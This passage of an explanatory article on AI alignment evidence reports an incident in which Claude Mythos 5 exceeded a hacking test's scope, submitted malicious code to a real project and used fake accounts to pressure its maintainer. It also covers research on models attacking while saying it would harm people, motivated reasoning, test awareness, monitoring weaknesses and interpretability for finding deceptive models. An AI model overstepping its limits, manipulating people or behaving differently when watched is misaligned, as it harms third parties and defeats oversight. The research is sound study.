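Developers can also ask a model what it thinks is right, but an incident in July 2026 showed that the answer may reveal little about how it will act. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*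 (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known that they were real. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulated internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

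With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs. The instruction greatly reduced attacks, but the facts that would have justified it had no observed effect on whether the model attacked.

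Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The mismatch between what the models said and what they did depends somewhat on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this. A question about harm also raises the subject, which a hacking task doesn't do. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks involved any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5's reasoning addressed whether the maintainer was real, it was often poor. For example,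 it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

The experiment covers only hacking tasks, so it doesn't show how often models' words and actions differ in other settings. But it does show that a questionnaire about values can't replace a test of behaviour. In a survey, Mythos 5 might well have expressed the same opinions about attacking strangers as most people.

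The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, where Santos-Grueiro's problem came up in practice. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Signs of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently when it believes they are real.

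### A low risk and inadequate evidence

A model's alignment can remain in doubt without the model being very dangerous. Anthropic's risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

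These verdicts are compatible because a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and able to cause one. The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

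METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of an earlier Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agrees that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but finds that Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this. The review relies partly on METR's own tests, which indicated that the model couldn't do such research in key fields.

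An argument from limited ability is often easier to check than one from good character, although a model might hide what it can do. But the argument no longer holds once a more capable model is built, and the doubts about alignment remain. The October review was fairly brief and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. The reviewers say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

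### Whether internal evidence can fill the gap

If two policies behave alike in every test, researchers could try to tell them apart by looking inside the model. This is the main argument for using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, as evidence of alignment. A model that behaves well only in tests must have some internal signal that it is being tested. If researchers found and suppressed that signal, they could see whether the model still behaved well.

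The study of subliminal learning shows that researchers can trace a hidden trait to the cue that triggers it. Nief and colleagues switched their student model's add-ons on and off at individual words. Most of the model's preference for cats or eagles remained when the add-ons were active only at the word "Qwen" in the instructions, and the preference disappeared when they were active everywhere else. However, the researchers already knew which trait to look for because they had put it there.

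Finding an unknown fault, or showing that there is none, is much harder. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive models. Current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Nanda doesn't think tests of behaviour alone will be reliable either, and recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. Santos-Grueiro agrees that evidence from inside a model could in principle distinguish between policies that tests can't. But nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial rule that happens to work in the test.

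On either position, internal evidence can be useful without being conclusive. After clean tests, the developer in the earlier example thinks a sound model is 14 times as likely as one with a hidden fault. Suppose an internal check flags 80% of models with hidden faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the check finds nothing, a sound model becomes about 66 times as likely. No number of similar tests could have raised the ratio that much. But the 80% is hard to establish, because researchers can measure a detection rate on models in which they planted faults, but they don't know whether it would be the same for faults that arose by accident.
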